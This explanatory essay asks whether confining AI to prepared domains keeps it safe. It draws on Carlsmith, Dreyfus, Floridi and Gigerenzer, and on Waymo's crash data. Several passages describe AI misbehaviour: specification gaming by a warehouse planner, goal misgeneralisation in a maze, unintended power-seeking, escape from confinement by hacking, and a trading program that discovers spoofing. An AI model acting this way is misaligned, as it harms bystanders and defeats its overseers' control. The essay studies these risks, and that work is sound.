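# Can AI be kept safe by confining it to well-specified domains?

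## The argument for confinement and the argument against it

Confining artificial intelligence (AI) means using it only in surroundings that people have made uniform and described in advance. Driverless metro trains, for example, run on fenced tracks, always make the same stops, and open their doors only at platforms. Some writers argue that AI works well only in such surroundings, that it does only what its designers enabled there, and that making it safe is therefore ordinary engineering. Others reply that a system that learns how its surroundings work and searches for plans will find possibilities nobody foresaw, however carefully people prepare.

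The two sides disagree about how much of the alignment problem confinement would remove. The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to act as its designers or users intend, even in situations they did not foresee. In such situations, there may be no intention for the system to follow. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), an analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a robot in an asteroid impact. There may be no answer to whether its designers meant it to react in some particular way. Confinement is attractive because it promises to keep the system out of situations its designers did not foresee.

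### The basic terms

An imaginary warehouse robot illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its floor is a grid of square cells with a printed code on each, all the shelves have the same feet, and people stay behind a fence. This is a prepared domain, which means the surroundings have been made uniform and described in advance, so that situations differ only in ways the designers have listed (where the robot stands, which way it faces, whether its fork is up, where the shelves are). The robot's action space, the set of elementary actions open to it, consists of six commands: forward one cell, back one cell, turn left, turn right, lift, and lower. A specification is the written or coded statement of what the robot may do and what counts as success.

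The owner wants a warehouse that runs well. Nobody can write that down as a formula, so the software scores the robot on something it can count, such as the number of shelves cleared from the packing area per hour. A proxy objective is a measure like this, which a system is scored on in place of what its designers want. An optimiser is a process that searches among many possible actions, plans or designs for those that score best on some measure. The robot's route planner is an optimiser, and so is a training procedure that adjusts a neural network to raise its score. Generalisation is performing well in situations that differ from those in training.

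The argument against confinement also uses the term "world model", which means an internal representation from which a system can predict what its actions will lead to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes how loosely the term is used, and some people would say that any rule for choosing actions implicitly contains such a model. A world model does not have to capture everything about the surroundings; the robot's can leave out the colour of the walls.

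### Three claims

The case for confinement contains three claims that people tend to present as one, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

The capability claim is that AI systems work well only in prepared domains. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues for something close to this when he describes "enveloping", which means shaping an environment to fit a machine's limited abilities. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), he forecasts where AI will succeed, but he does not argue that an enveloped machine can do no harm.

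Much of the argument depends on whether people must be able to describe a task before a machine can do it. *Generators Of Disagreement With AI Alignment* (George3d6, 2022), a LessWrong forum post, attributes part of the disagreement about AI risk to different guesses about how much of the world people can turn into accurate data and how valuable that data is. The post suggests that data can be used to predict protein structures, but that easing a stiff neck takes a masseur's hands. A commenter, lc, rejected this division because researchers already train systems to handle language and images, which people handle without being able to state the rules. If lc is right, only older methods of programming require a description in advance, and the capability claim loses its best support.

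The safety claim is that in a prepared domain a system does only what its designers enabled. But "enabled" is ambiguous. The designers of the warehouse robot enabled each of its six commands, and critics ask whether doing so also enabled everything the commands can bring about in combination.

The confinement claim is that people can and will keep AI systems in prepared domains. Whether they can depends on locks, software permissions and supervision, and on how capable the confined system is. Carlsmith compares an AI system to a contractor who has no access to the company's bank account. That precaution works until the contractor is good enough at hacking. Whether people will keep AI systems confined depends on money, competition and law.

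If all three claims hold, the alignment problem shrinks to roughly the following procedure. Engineers take one domain, list its situations, write the specification, test or prove the system's behaviour across the list, and add a mechanism that stops the system whenever it meets a situation not on the list. They then repeat this for the next domain. The difficult requirement to handle unforeseen situations no longer applies, because there are none. George3d6 leans towards a similar view, preferring to treat AI as "a hard engineering safety problem", with measures such as taking security-critical software off the internet.

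Carlsmith has a more exact version of the same division of labour. Designers have to make a system that behaves acceptably on some set of inputs X, and they or others have to restrict its inputs to X. The larger X is, the less restriction is needed. He is writing about the unintended pursuit of power, but the scheme fits any kind of bad behaviour. In its terms, the safety claim is that preparation makes it easy to get good behaviour on X, and the confinement claim is that the restriction to X will last. The capability claim matters because if a system is useless outside its domain, nobody gains by taking it out, and if it gets out anyway, it is too clumsy to achieve much.

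What if only some of the claims hold?

- If the capability claim alone is false, confinement survives as a policy. An owner or a regulator can hold a very able system to one warehouse. But this now costs something, since the owner gives up whatever the system could have earned elsewhere, and somebody has to enforce it. Carlsmith lists what pulls the other way: a general system needs no replacement when the factory changes its product, and one assistant is easier to deal with than four specialised ones.
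- If the safety claim alone is false, AI stays in its domains and can still do damage there. How much depends on the domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, judge that the harm from agents in fully contained or simulated environments is generally limited to that environment. A warehouse is physical, though. On their scale of potential impact, which they offer as a rough guide, an agent with a constrained set of actions in the physical world ranks level with one that has comprehensive control of a simulation.
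- If the confinement claim alone is false, every domain may come with a sound safety case, and the cases stop applying when systems leave. Nobody need move a machine for this to happen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that new tools or a memory can turn the same underlying model into a different kind of agent.
- If the capability claim is the only true one, the remaining protection is incompetence outside the domain, and every improvement in generalisation wears it down.

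### The reply in four steps

The argument against confinement is aimed mainly at the safety claim.

1. Situations share regularities. A shelf in one aisle moves like a shelf in another.
2. A system can learn these regularities, and so predict the results of actions it has never tried.
3. A system that plans with them can reach outcomes that nobody listed.
4. Some of those outcomes score well on the proxy objective and are unwanted.

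Nothing in this requires untidy surroundings. If anything, preparation helps the learner, since making a domain uniform means adding regularities to it.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that learning of this kind will occur. The paper considers agents that observe their environment completely and can pursue a wide range of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a given state, while falling short of the best possible performance by no more than a fixed margin. Any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of the environment, and the information needed to simulate that environment is present in its rule for choosing actions. Developers who want agents this flexible therefore cannot avoid the model by picking a training method that does not explicitly build one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and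 Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that are partly hidden and partly random.

The theorem concerns agents with many goals, so a defender of confinement can reply that it does not cover a robot that only ever carries one shelf along one route. The confinement claim then depends on whether customers will be content with that robot.

On planning, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts two kinds of learner. One has learned only what to do for a particular task and must start from scratch when the task changes. The other has learned a model of how its surroundings respond, so it can keep that model when given a new goal and simulate possible futures before acting. This ability takes a system beyond the designers' list because it can simulate whatever the model can predict, including plans that no person has considered.

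The last step is the one open to dispute, because an unforeseen solution can still be a wanted one. Carlsmith notes that the designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, did not foresee its every move and still got the strong play they intended. People use optimisers to get solutions they would not have thought of. Problems arise when the proxy being optimised differs from the purpose it is meant to serve. A government that pays railway builders by the mile of track, for example, gets unnecessary track. In AI systems this is called specification gaming. Carlsmith argues that a proxy correlates with what people want under ordinary conditions, but that optimising hard for the proxy can break the correlation.

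He also concedes that such failures are generally easy to fix in fairly weak systems with a limited range of inputs. This favours confinement, because a prepared domain limits the range of inputs. The dispute is therefore over what happens as the systems get stronger. The four steps show that unwanted, high-scoring outcomes can exist, but not how common they are in any given domain.

### Six commands, twelve steps

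Suppose the warehouse robot plans 12 commands ahead and chooses from 6 commands at each step. It has 6^12 = 2,176,782,336 possible sequences. A reviewer who looked at one per second would need about 69 years. Adding a seventh command to choose from would multiply the number of sequences by more than six.

One of the two billion plans is to lift, go forward three times, turn left, go forward six times, and lower. It takes a shelf out of the packing area and sets it down in front of a fire door. The planner selects this plan because the cell by the door is the nearest empty one, which makes the plan the fastest way to clear shelves. Nothing has malfunctioned. The grid, the codes and the shelves are all as the designers described them, and the robot has used only commands that they approved. But when the designers approved the six commands, they did not review everything the commands can do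 together.

Many of the sequences, however, end in the same state. For example, a robot that turns left and then right faces the way it did before. Safety depends on which states the robot can reach, so if engineers can show that every reachable state is harmless, the number of sequences does not matter.

The engineers can do this for a simple robot. If the floor has 600 cells, and the robot can face four directions with its fork up or down, the robot by itself has 600 × 4 × 2 = 4,800 states. A computer goes through the harmless states and checks whether any of the six commands leads to a harmful one, which takes at most 28,800 checks. If none does, and the robot starts in a harmless state, no sequence of commands can do damage, however long it is. If the check finds a command that leads to a harmful state, the engineers block that command in the state where it would do so.

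The movable shelves make this harder, because their positions are part of the state too. Ten identical shelves can stand on 600 cells in about 1.5 × 10^21 ways, far too many to check one by one. Engineers then need a general rule and a proof that it always holds. This is easy for a fire door, where the rule could be that the robot never lowers a shelf on a cell next to the door, wherever the other shelves are.

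The harder requirement is that someone thought to put the fire door on the map. If the map shows only cells and shelves, every state passes the check, including the one that blocks the exit. A proof over states replaces two billion sequences with two requirements: the description must include everything that matters, and the list of harms must be complete. That exchange looks worthwhile for a fenced warehouse, but less so for a system whose actions are e-mails, because it is unclear what a complete list of harmful states would be.

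### Error, and success at the wrong thing

Most people would expect a warehouse accident to be an error, such as a robot driving into a rack because a printed code has worn off and its estimate of its position is wrong by one cell. That kind of error occurs because the surroundings no longer match their description. The blocked fire door was a different kind of failure, because the surroundings matched the description perfectly and the robot succeeded at the wrong thing.

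Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behaviour from failures of competence. If a system that trades shares loses money because it mispredicted a price, its behaviour was unintended, but its objective was fine. Misaligned behaviour, in his sense, comes from the objective and is typically "unintended but still competent". He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous test for telling the two apart in every case.

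The distinction matters for confinement because error and a bad objective need different remedies. Making the surroundings more uniform reduces error, but it does not solve the fire door problem and may make it slightly worse, because a planner in predictable surroundings carries out unwanted plans as reliably as wanted ones. Greater capability also reduces error, but it widens the range of plans that a system with a bad objective can choose. A low collision rate is therefore good evidence about error but rather weak evidence about the objective.

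Some failures involve both changed surroundings and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. In an example that Carlsmith takes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, designers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to find green arrows instead of exits. In a maze where the arrow is elsewhere, it will then go expertly to the arrow.

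A defender of confinement can answer that in a properly prepared domain the arrow is always at the exit, so the flaw never shows. Carlsmith calls such a system "practically aligned", meaning that it does not misbehave on any input it will in fact receive, whatever it might do on others. He accepts that this is what ultimately counts. But he doubts that anyone can limit the inputs in use to those seen in training, partly because the world changes and partly because the system's own actions change it. The warehouse robot, for example, moves shelves all day, so its designers have to describe the arrangements it will produce as well as the one they set up.

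## Blocks worlds, dishwashers and warehouses: surroundings built for the machine

The debate over the capability claim began long before warehouse robots existed. Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put much of their group's effort into what they called micro-worlds. A micro-world is a model of a small part of life, so simplified that, as they admitted, almost everything true in it would be false of the real thing. They planned to get programs working in small worlds and then enlarge the worlds. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, their best-known critic, recalled that researchers hoped to duplicate human intelligence in this way, and that Minsky expected the field to solve the problem within a generation.

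### What SHRDLU could do

The most famous micro-world was a simulated table, shown on a screen, with coloured blocks, some pyramids and a box. Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called SHRDLU that moved these objects with a simulated arm and followed orders typed in English. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU worked out which block "it" referred to, cleared away anything on top of that block, and carried out the order. It kept a record of the goal of each movement, so it could also report why it had moved something. A user could define a new word, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then ask for one.

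In SHRDLU, the meaning of a word was a piece of program. "Red" was a test on a stored property, and "pick up" was a procedure for the arm. This gave Winograd an elegant way to resolve ambiguous sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or that it should go onto a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU chose between these readings by checking whether a blue pyramid was standing on a block at that moment.

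The check worked only because the database was complete. It held every object on the table and every property a word could refer to, and nothing moved unless the arm moved it. The program had no information about anything outside this prepared domain. A user could tell SHRDLU that he owned the blocks that were not red, and it would answer questions about what he owned. But Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, pointed out that in SHRDLU, owning an object meant only that the object carried a label. Nothing in the program connected owning a box with having paid for it or with minding when somebody takes it away.

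### Dreyfus's objection and Papert's reply

In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world, so success there is not partial success in the everyday world. His argument does not depend on finding fault with SHRDLU's performance at the table.

Suppose researchers want to build a micro-world of trading, in which one child offers another a lollipop for a ball. Whether this is a fair swap, a bribe or a joke depends on what people know about presents, friendship, sweets and promises. If the researchers leave this knowledge out, they have written the rules of a board game that resembles trading, but to include it they would have to write down much of the rest of life. In Dreyfus's account, specialised worlds such as business or the theatre are local elaborations of an everyday life that everyone in them already understands,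 so combining micro-worlds would not produce that everyday life, however many there were.

Experience gave this some support. In his lecture Dreyfus mentions the trouble that Eugene Charniak, another MIT researcher, had with language programs for children's stories. In a story of this type, a girl wonders whether a boy would like a kite for his birthday, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. Any reader gathers she cannot afford the kite. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs facts about birthdays, shops, money and the noise of coins, none of which are in the story. Winograd later came to accept much of Dreyfus's view.

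The argument is strongest against AI that relies on a hand-written representation of the world. In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two rival programmes from the 1950s onwards. One used computers to manipulate symbols that represent the world formally, and the other used them to model the brain. SHRDLU belongs to the first. Somebody has to write its representation of the world, and Hubert Dreyfus's objection is that nobody could ever finish writing one for everyday life. A neural network doesn't need anyone to write one, because it extracts regularities from a vast quantity of text. Today's language models cope easily with the piggy bank example without a hand-written theory of money, though people can still dispute whether they understand money.

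Papert's memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) replied to Dreyfus's papers from 1965 and 1967, before SHRDLU and the argument about micro-worlds. The memo is extremely rude, but its complaints about how Dreyfus reasons also apply to the micro-worlds argument, and they are relevant to any version of the capability claim.

Papert separates three assertions that he thinks Dreyfus treats as one: that there is a limit to what computers can do, that AI research has stagnated, and that the limit lies only a little beyond what programs already do. He thinks the existence of a limit has no bearing on research until someone says where it is. He answers the charge of stagnation by comparing AI with aviation. The pioneers built whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of supersonic airliners worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. Someone who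 counts only finished machines will mistake the later period for stagnation.

Papert's sharpest criticism concerns the third assertion. He says Dreyfus takes the failure of one algorithm to show that no algorithm can do the job. For example, Dreyfus assumes that a computer looking up a name in a long list must go through the items one at a time. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. For a million names, that takes at most 20 comparisons. Papert also objects to the question "can computers play chess, yes or no?", because some computers play to some degree, and a larger one may play better. He asks what would follow if a machine had a thousand or a million times the capacity. Dreyfus had lost a game to a chess program while one of his papers was in press.

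None of this shows how a program could progress from handling coloured blocks to understanding a birthday party. Dreyfus was largely right about that for the programs of his time, and enlarging hand-written worlds did not lead to general intelligence. But Papert was right that the limits of those programs did not apply to computers in general. A good capability claim therefore has to include the kind of machine and roughly where it will fail.

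### Difficulty, complexity and the dishwasher

Floridi comes closer to this standard because he starts from what machines are good and bad at. He distinguishes a task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is the amount of computation the task takes, in steps and memory, and difficulty is the amount of skill, mainly physical. Turning on a light is low on both scales. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, because it takes few steps but nimble fingers. Washing a pile of dishes takes many steps and little skill, and ironing shirts is high on both scales.

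Computers handle enormous complexity well but do badly at tasks that require skill. So Floridi expects successful engineers to turn difficult tasks into complex ones by changing the surroundings. He calls this "enveloping", a term from industrial robotics, where the envelope is the space within which a robot can work successfully.

A person washing dishes has to see which plates are greasy, hold them without dropping them, and scrub the right places. A dishwasher needs none of these skills, because it is a waterproof box in which racks hold the plates still while jets of water hit everything, clean or dirty. A person still does the skilled work of loading it. With its robotic shelves, Amazon applies the same principle on a larger scale, designing the entire warehouse to suit the robots.

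Sometimes engineers change the object instead of the room. In 2017 the head of Adidas complained that no technology existed for putting laces into shoes. By then Nike had launched a self-tightening shoe with a sensor, a motor and cables, so nobody has to build a robot to tie it. By the same reasoning, Floridi expects driverless cars to become commonplace once people have enveloped the roads, and household robots to look more like washing machines than butlers.

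This position is stronger than Dreyfus's, partly because Floridi claims less. He describes a trade-off in which more sophisticated machines need less enveloping, and says the limits of enveloping depend on ingenuity, cost and customers' preferences, not on mathematical proof. On this account, how much preparation a machine requires is partly an economic question. People will prepare a machine's surroundings when that is cheaper than making the machine more skilful, and they will need to prepare less if machines become more skilful. Floridi's forecast can therefore be a good guide to a given decade without supporting the claim that AI can *only* work in prepared domains.

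The dishwasher shows that preparation can replace skill, but it contains hardly any AI. Because its designers never tried to do without preparation, we can't use it to estimate how much a more capable machine would need.

### Rules that create an activity and rules that restrict one

Floridi's other argument is about data. Most learning systems depend on records of past events, which he calls historical data. For example, DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London used 14,884 eye scans to train a system to recommend which patients to refer to a specialist. Someone has to collect such records, and the supply is limited. In some domains, however, a system can produce its own training data, and Floridi explains which ones by distinguishing two types of rule.

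Constitutive rules create the activity they govern. Chess moves would not exist without the rules of chess, which fix exactly which moves are possible in any position. Constraining rules restrict something that people could already do. People kicked balls before football existed, and the laws of football define which kicks are legal but do not determine what happens when a player kicks the ball.

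A program needs only the rules of chess to generate real games as training data. It picks a legal move, computes the resulting position, picks a reply, and continues until the game ends. The record is as authentic as that of a world championship match. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million such games against itself. To generate football matches, programmers would first need a simulator of muscles, grass and air, and any error in the simulator would end up in the data.

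Floridi concludes that AI can become the best player of an activity if people can do two things:

1. turn the activity into a game, with players, rules and a goal;
2. give the game constitutive rules, so that the rules alone generate every possible move.

Floridi calls this "ludification". It does not work for brain tumours. A tumour presumably follows some laws as it grows, but nobody knows them well enough to write them down, so a program cannot generate tumours by following them. Researchers must still use scans of real patients, or hybrid data, which a program generates by imitating real examples. Floridi does not regard the division as strict, and he notes that systems trained on historical data can still outperform experts.

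The distinction offers the best explanation for the capability claim. When a game's rules are complete, a program can practise accurately and without limit, which can produce very strong play. Enveloping looks like an attempt to get the same advantage in a physical place. In the previous section's imaginary warehouse, the designers can use a short set of rules to predict nearly everything the robot can cause, so they can let the planner practise in a simulator overnight.

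But the same mechanism also supplies the second and third steps of the critics' argument against confinement. A system that can generate any legal sequence of moves can explore sequences no person has tried, and complete rules make its predictions about them reliable. This does no harm in chess, because the rules also define winning and the players want nothing else from the program. The warehouse rules, however, define only the simulated warehouse, and the real building has a fire door even if the rules leave it out.

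### Stable worlds and predictable people

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reaches a similar view from the study of human judgement. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) he proposes a "stable-world principle": complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. He argues that people evolved to deal with uncertainty and can often manage with simple rules and little data.

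One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu-related doctor visits from people's searches. In 2009 swine flu arrived outside the usual season, and the service missed it. Google's engineers revised the model, but in later years it overestimated flu for long periods, and the company eventually stopped publishing the estimates. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that using the most recent official count of doctor visits as the forecast was more accurate. People's searches depended on news and worry as well as on flu, and those relationships kept changing.

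Some things are stable without anyone having prepared them, such as the movements of the planets, while a carefully prepared factory may become unstable when a supplier changes the parts. The stable-world principle therefore covers more than the capability claim does, because under it, AI can work well in surroundings that no one has prepared, as long as the patterns last.

The principle also needs care in use. Language models do well with English, which nobody prepared or fully described. A supporter could rightly answer that usage is quite stable and the data plentiful. But if every success counts as evidence that the domain was stable all along, the principle can never be wrong. It does make a prediction where somebody can measure stability beforehand, for example by checking whether last year's relation between searches and illness still holds this year.

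Gigerenzer adds that people who want better performance from AI have a reason to make the surroundings more stable and human behaviour more predictable. Enveloping can therefore restrict people. A telephone system that recognises eight phrases works well once callers have learned to use only those eight, and a warehouse robot does once staff stay behind the fence. In both cases, the list of situations stays complete because people have stopped doing things that are not on it. Floridi raises the same worry in *Enveloping the World*, asking whether technologies will force people to adjust to them because that is sometimes the only way to make things work.

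Designers who confine an AI to a prepared domain must therefore describe the people in it as well as the objects. People are also the most likely to depart from that description, since someone might, for example, climb a fence to fetch a dropped phone.

### Certainty and scope

By 2025 the capability claim was hard to defend in its old form, because generative systems were taking in unstructured text, images, audio and code, and coping well with noise. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, accepts this and makes a claim about proof instead. He proposes that no AI system can have both a very wide domain and a guarantee of correct answers. In his view, a pocket calculator can be infallible because it does so little, but no training can remove all risk of error from a system that accepts photographs and prose.

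He states this as an inequality between two quantities. Let M be an AI system that computes a function f, which assigns an output from a set O to each input x in a set I. The first quantity is certainty:

C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

Spec(x) is the correct answer for input x, and Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)] is the probability that the system gives a different answer. The supremum, "sup", is the highest such probability over all the inputs in I (strictly, the lowest number that none of them exceeds). So C(M) depends only on the system's worst input. It is 1 if the system is certain to be right on every input, and 0 if the system always gets even one input wrong, however well it does on the rest.

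The second quantity is scope:

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints an object. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than the record itself. Floridi uses K(I) and K(O) as stand-ins for the breadth of a system's inputs and outputs.

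The conjecture is that there is one constant k, the same for all systems, such that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system satisfies

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

If C(M) is 1, then S(M) cannot exceed k, so only a narrow system can be perfect. Another version, 1 − C(M)·S(M) ≥ k, does not match this claim, because it rearranges to C(M)·S(M) ≤ 1 − k. Floridi thanks Alberto Messina for showing him that an earlier formulation contained mistakes.

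The idea behind the formula is plausible, and Floridi supports it with results from several fields. For example, no program can verify every other program, and learning theory shows that a learner with a richer set of hypotheses needs more examples. These results make some tension between breadth and guarantees likely, but they do not imply the specific product in the formula. Engineers need to verify only the program they have written, and the learning results concern average error, whereas C(M) concerns the worst case.

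One problem with the formula is that K(I) can fall as the input set grows, because Kolmogorov complexity measures how irregular a set is. Suppose a stock system answers queries about 1,000 parts, whose ten-digit numbers were drawn at random. The shortest program that prints this set needs roughly 25,000 bits to specify which numbers are in it. If the system instead accepts every ten-digit number, the input set is ten million times larger, but a one-line loop can print it, so K(I) is much smaller. The set of all possible strings up to a given length has a very short description for the same reason.

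The input set of a language model can fairly be defined as the prompts that people would sensibly write, rather than all strings. That set has a very long description, which preserves the intuition about language models. This definition does not help with the stock system, where the wider domain still has the lower score.

The size of k causes another problem. According to Generoso Immediato (2025), in *No Universal Hyperbola*, the published conjecture puts k between 0 and 1, but S(M) is a number of bits. He considers the version of Kolmogorov complexity in which no valid program may be the beginning of another, so that the computer can tell where each one ends. An empty program would be the beginning of every program, so it cannot be valid, and every object needs at least one bit. I and O therefore need at least one bit each, which makes S(M) at least 2. But if C(M) is ½ or more, the inequality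 requires S(M) to be below 2. So no system that gets its worst input right at least half the time, including a pocket calculator, can satisfy the inequality.

Floridi could repair this by choosing a larger k or measuring scope in another unit, but neither change would answer Immediato's second argument. He takes a set of outputs as complex as he likes and fixes the correct answers. Since everything is finite, the system can look those answers up in a table. The stock system does this for 1,000 part numbers and always prints the right shelf, so C(M) is 1, while S(M) is about 25,000 or more. If k were below 1, the inequality would require C(M) to be less than 0.00004, so the system would have to be wrong more than 99.99% of the time on some part number. A lookup table need not make such errors. Raising k to a million does not help, because a long enough table would still violate the inequality.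 Immediato states his theorem for k below 1, but this part of the proof works for any constant.

The conjecture's remaining defence is the phrase "sufficiently expressive", which Floridi includes to exclude trivial devices. Few people would call a look-up table AI. Immediato answers that systems with finite domains motivated the conjecture, so a definition that excluded them would leave it with little of its original subject. As it stands, the formula is either false or unfinished, but the intuition behind it is easier to defend. Floridi says that, if forced to choose, he would expect the trade-off to turn out to be an "empirical regularity", and a table of part numbers is only weak evidence against a regularity about systems that handle prose.

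In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) raises the practical objection that an engineer or regulator cannot work out S(M) for a real system and check it against the bound, because no algorithm computes K for arbitrary objects. He also argues that certainty and scope depend on the domain and on the people who oversee the machine, as well as on the machine itself. This fits enveloping rather well, since a dishwasher's reliability depends on the box, the racks and the person who loads it.

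Spec is perhaps the better explanation for why wide domains lack guarantees. People can write down the correct shelf for every part, but they can't write down which summaries of a letter are correct, so for summaries there is no exact statement to prove. If so, guarantees depend on whether people can describe the right answer, and the size of the domain matters only because wide domains tend to contain more tasks where they can't.

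### What these authors say about danger

Dreyfus expected machines to fail and argued against people who promised otherwise. Gigerenzer worries about misplaced trust in algorithms and about surveillance. Floridi considers catastrophic forecasts about AI untestable and remarks that "Fear always sells well". The dangers he takes seriously are threats to privacy, the manipulation of people's choices, and people reshaping the world to suit machines. In his work on certainty and scope, he treats error as the danger and recommends fallbacks, insurance and periodic audits.

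None of them claims outright that a system proven correct inside its domain is safe there, but a reader could easily infer it. The inference fails because C(M) only compares what the system does with Spec, and Spec may leave out something that matters. A warehouse planner whose Spec is "the fastest plan for clearing the packing area" can have a certainty of exactly 1 and still put a shelf in front of the fire door.

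Floridi observes that some pressing problems in cyber-security, online commerce and financial markets arise within highly enveloped environments, where all the relevant data is machine-readable and programs can act in fractions of a second. An electronic exchange is about as well prepared as a domain can be, since it defines exactly how a trading program can place, change or cancel an order. Yet traders found that they could place large orders they didn't intend to fill, wait for others to react to the apparent demand, trade at the better price and cancel the large orders. Each command was available to everybody, but the combination, known as spoofing, misleads the rest of the market, and the United States outlawed it in 2010.

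People worked out spoofing with some help from software. A program that learns how other traders respond, and is scored only on profit, could find the same tactic by search. Enveloping explains why such a program might trade well, but gives no reason to expect it to avoid spoofing.

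## Driverless taxis in mapped cities

The best working example of AI confined to a stated domain operates on city streets, which are far less well prepared than a warehouse or an electronic exchange. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in ordinary traffic, but only in the areas and conditions for which the company has cleared them. It has about 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities and provides over 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

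### The operational design domain

Engineers call the stated conditions an operational design domain. The term comes from J3016, a standard issued by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. One example in the standard is a driverless lorry that carries parts along a prescribed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daytime.

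The standard also sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 3 system drives itself within its domain but may need a person to take over when something goes wrong. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, must handle these problems without a person within its domain. A Level 5 system would not be limited to a domain, but none exists yet.

J3016 supplies only vocabulary, so a company can define any domain without showing that its cars are safe there. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely in the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot demonstrate enough safety may have to restrict the conditions further.

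The safe state is called a minimal risk condition. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A taxi that develops a fault in a city centre might turn on its hazard lights, pull over, park and summon help. While doing this, it may briefly operate outside its domain. A system confined to a domain therefore needs some competence just beyond the boundary, at least enough to stop.

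### How Waymo prepares a city

Before Waymo opens a service, it sends cars with sensors through the streets to build a detailed three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings. A taxi's software later compares this map with what the car's cameras, radar and laser scanners detect to work out where the car is and what has changed since the mapping. The map does not contain pedestrians or other vehicles, so the software has to recognise them and predict their movements as it drives.

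The boundary is digital, and the software plans routes only on streets inside it. In California, Waymo needs official permission to move it. In its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), Waymo refers to a larger territory approved by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and asks a second regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan to go with it. Leaving out motorways limits the speeds the cars must handle, and Waymo suspends service in severe weather.

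When the software is unsure how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistant. This person sees the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, but the software still does the driving.

Waymo has prepared a description of the surroundings, but nobody has changed the streets themselves by fencing off pedestrians or rebuilding junctions. The description is much less complete than the one for the imaginary warehouse, whose designers listed every situation the robot could meet. An operational design domain lists conditions, such as "these streets, no snow", and any number of situations can arise while all the conditions hold.

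### The safety record

The newest figures come from the company itself. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its rates imply about 3 crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 182 and 1,023. The rates per million miles for these injury crashes are:

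| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate differs little between cities. Most of the variation in the last column comes from the human rate, so the choice of benchmark is important.

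Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers using the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed company study of the first 56.7 million miles. The company takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out motorways. It then weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods.

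Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report far smaller incidents than people do, so the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed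 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

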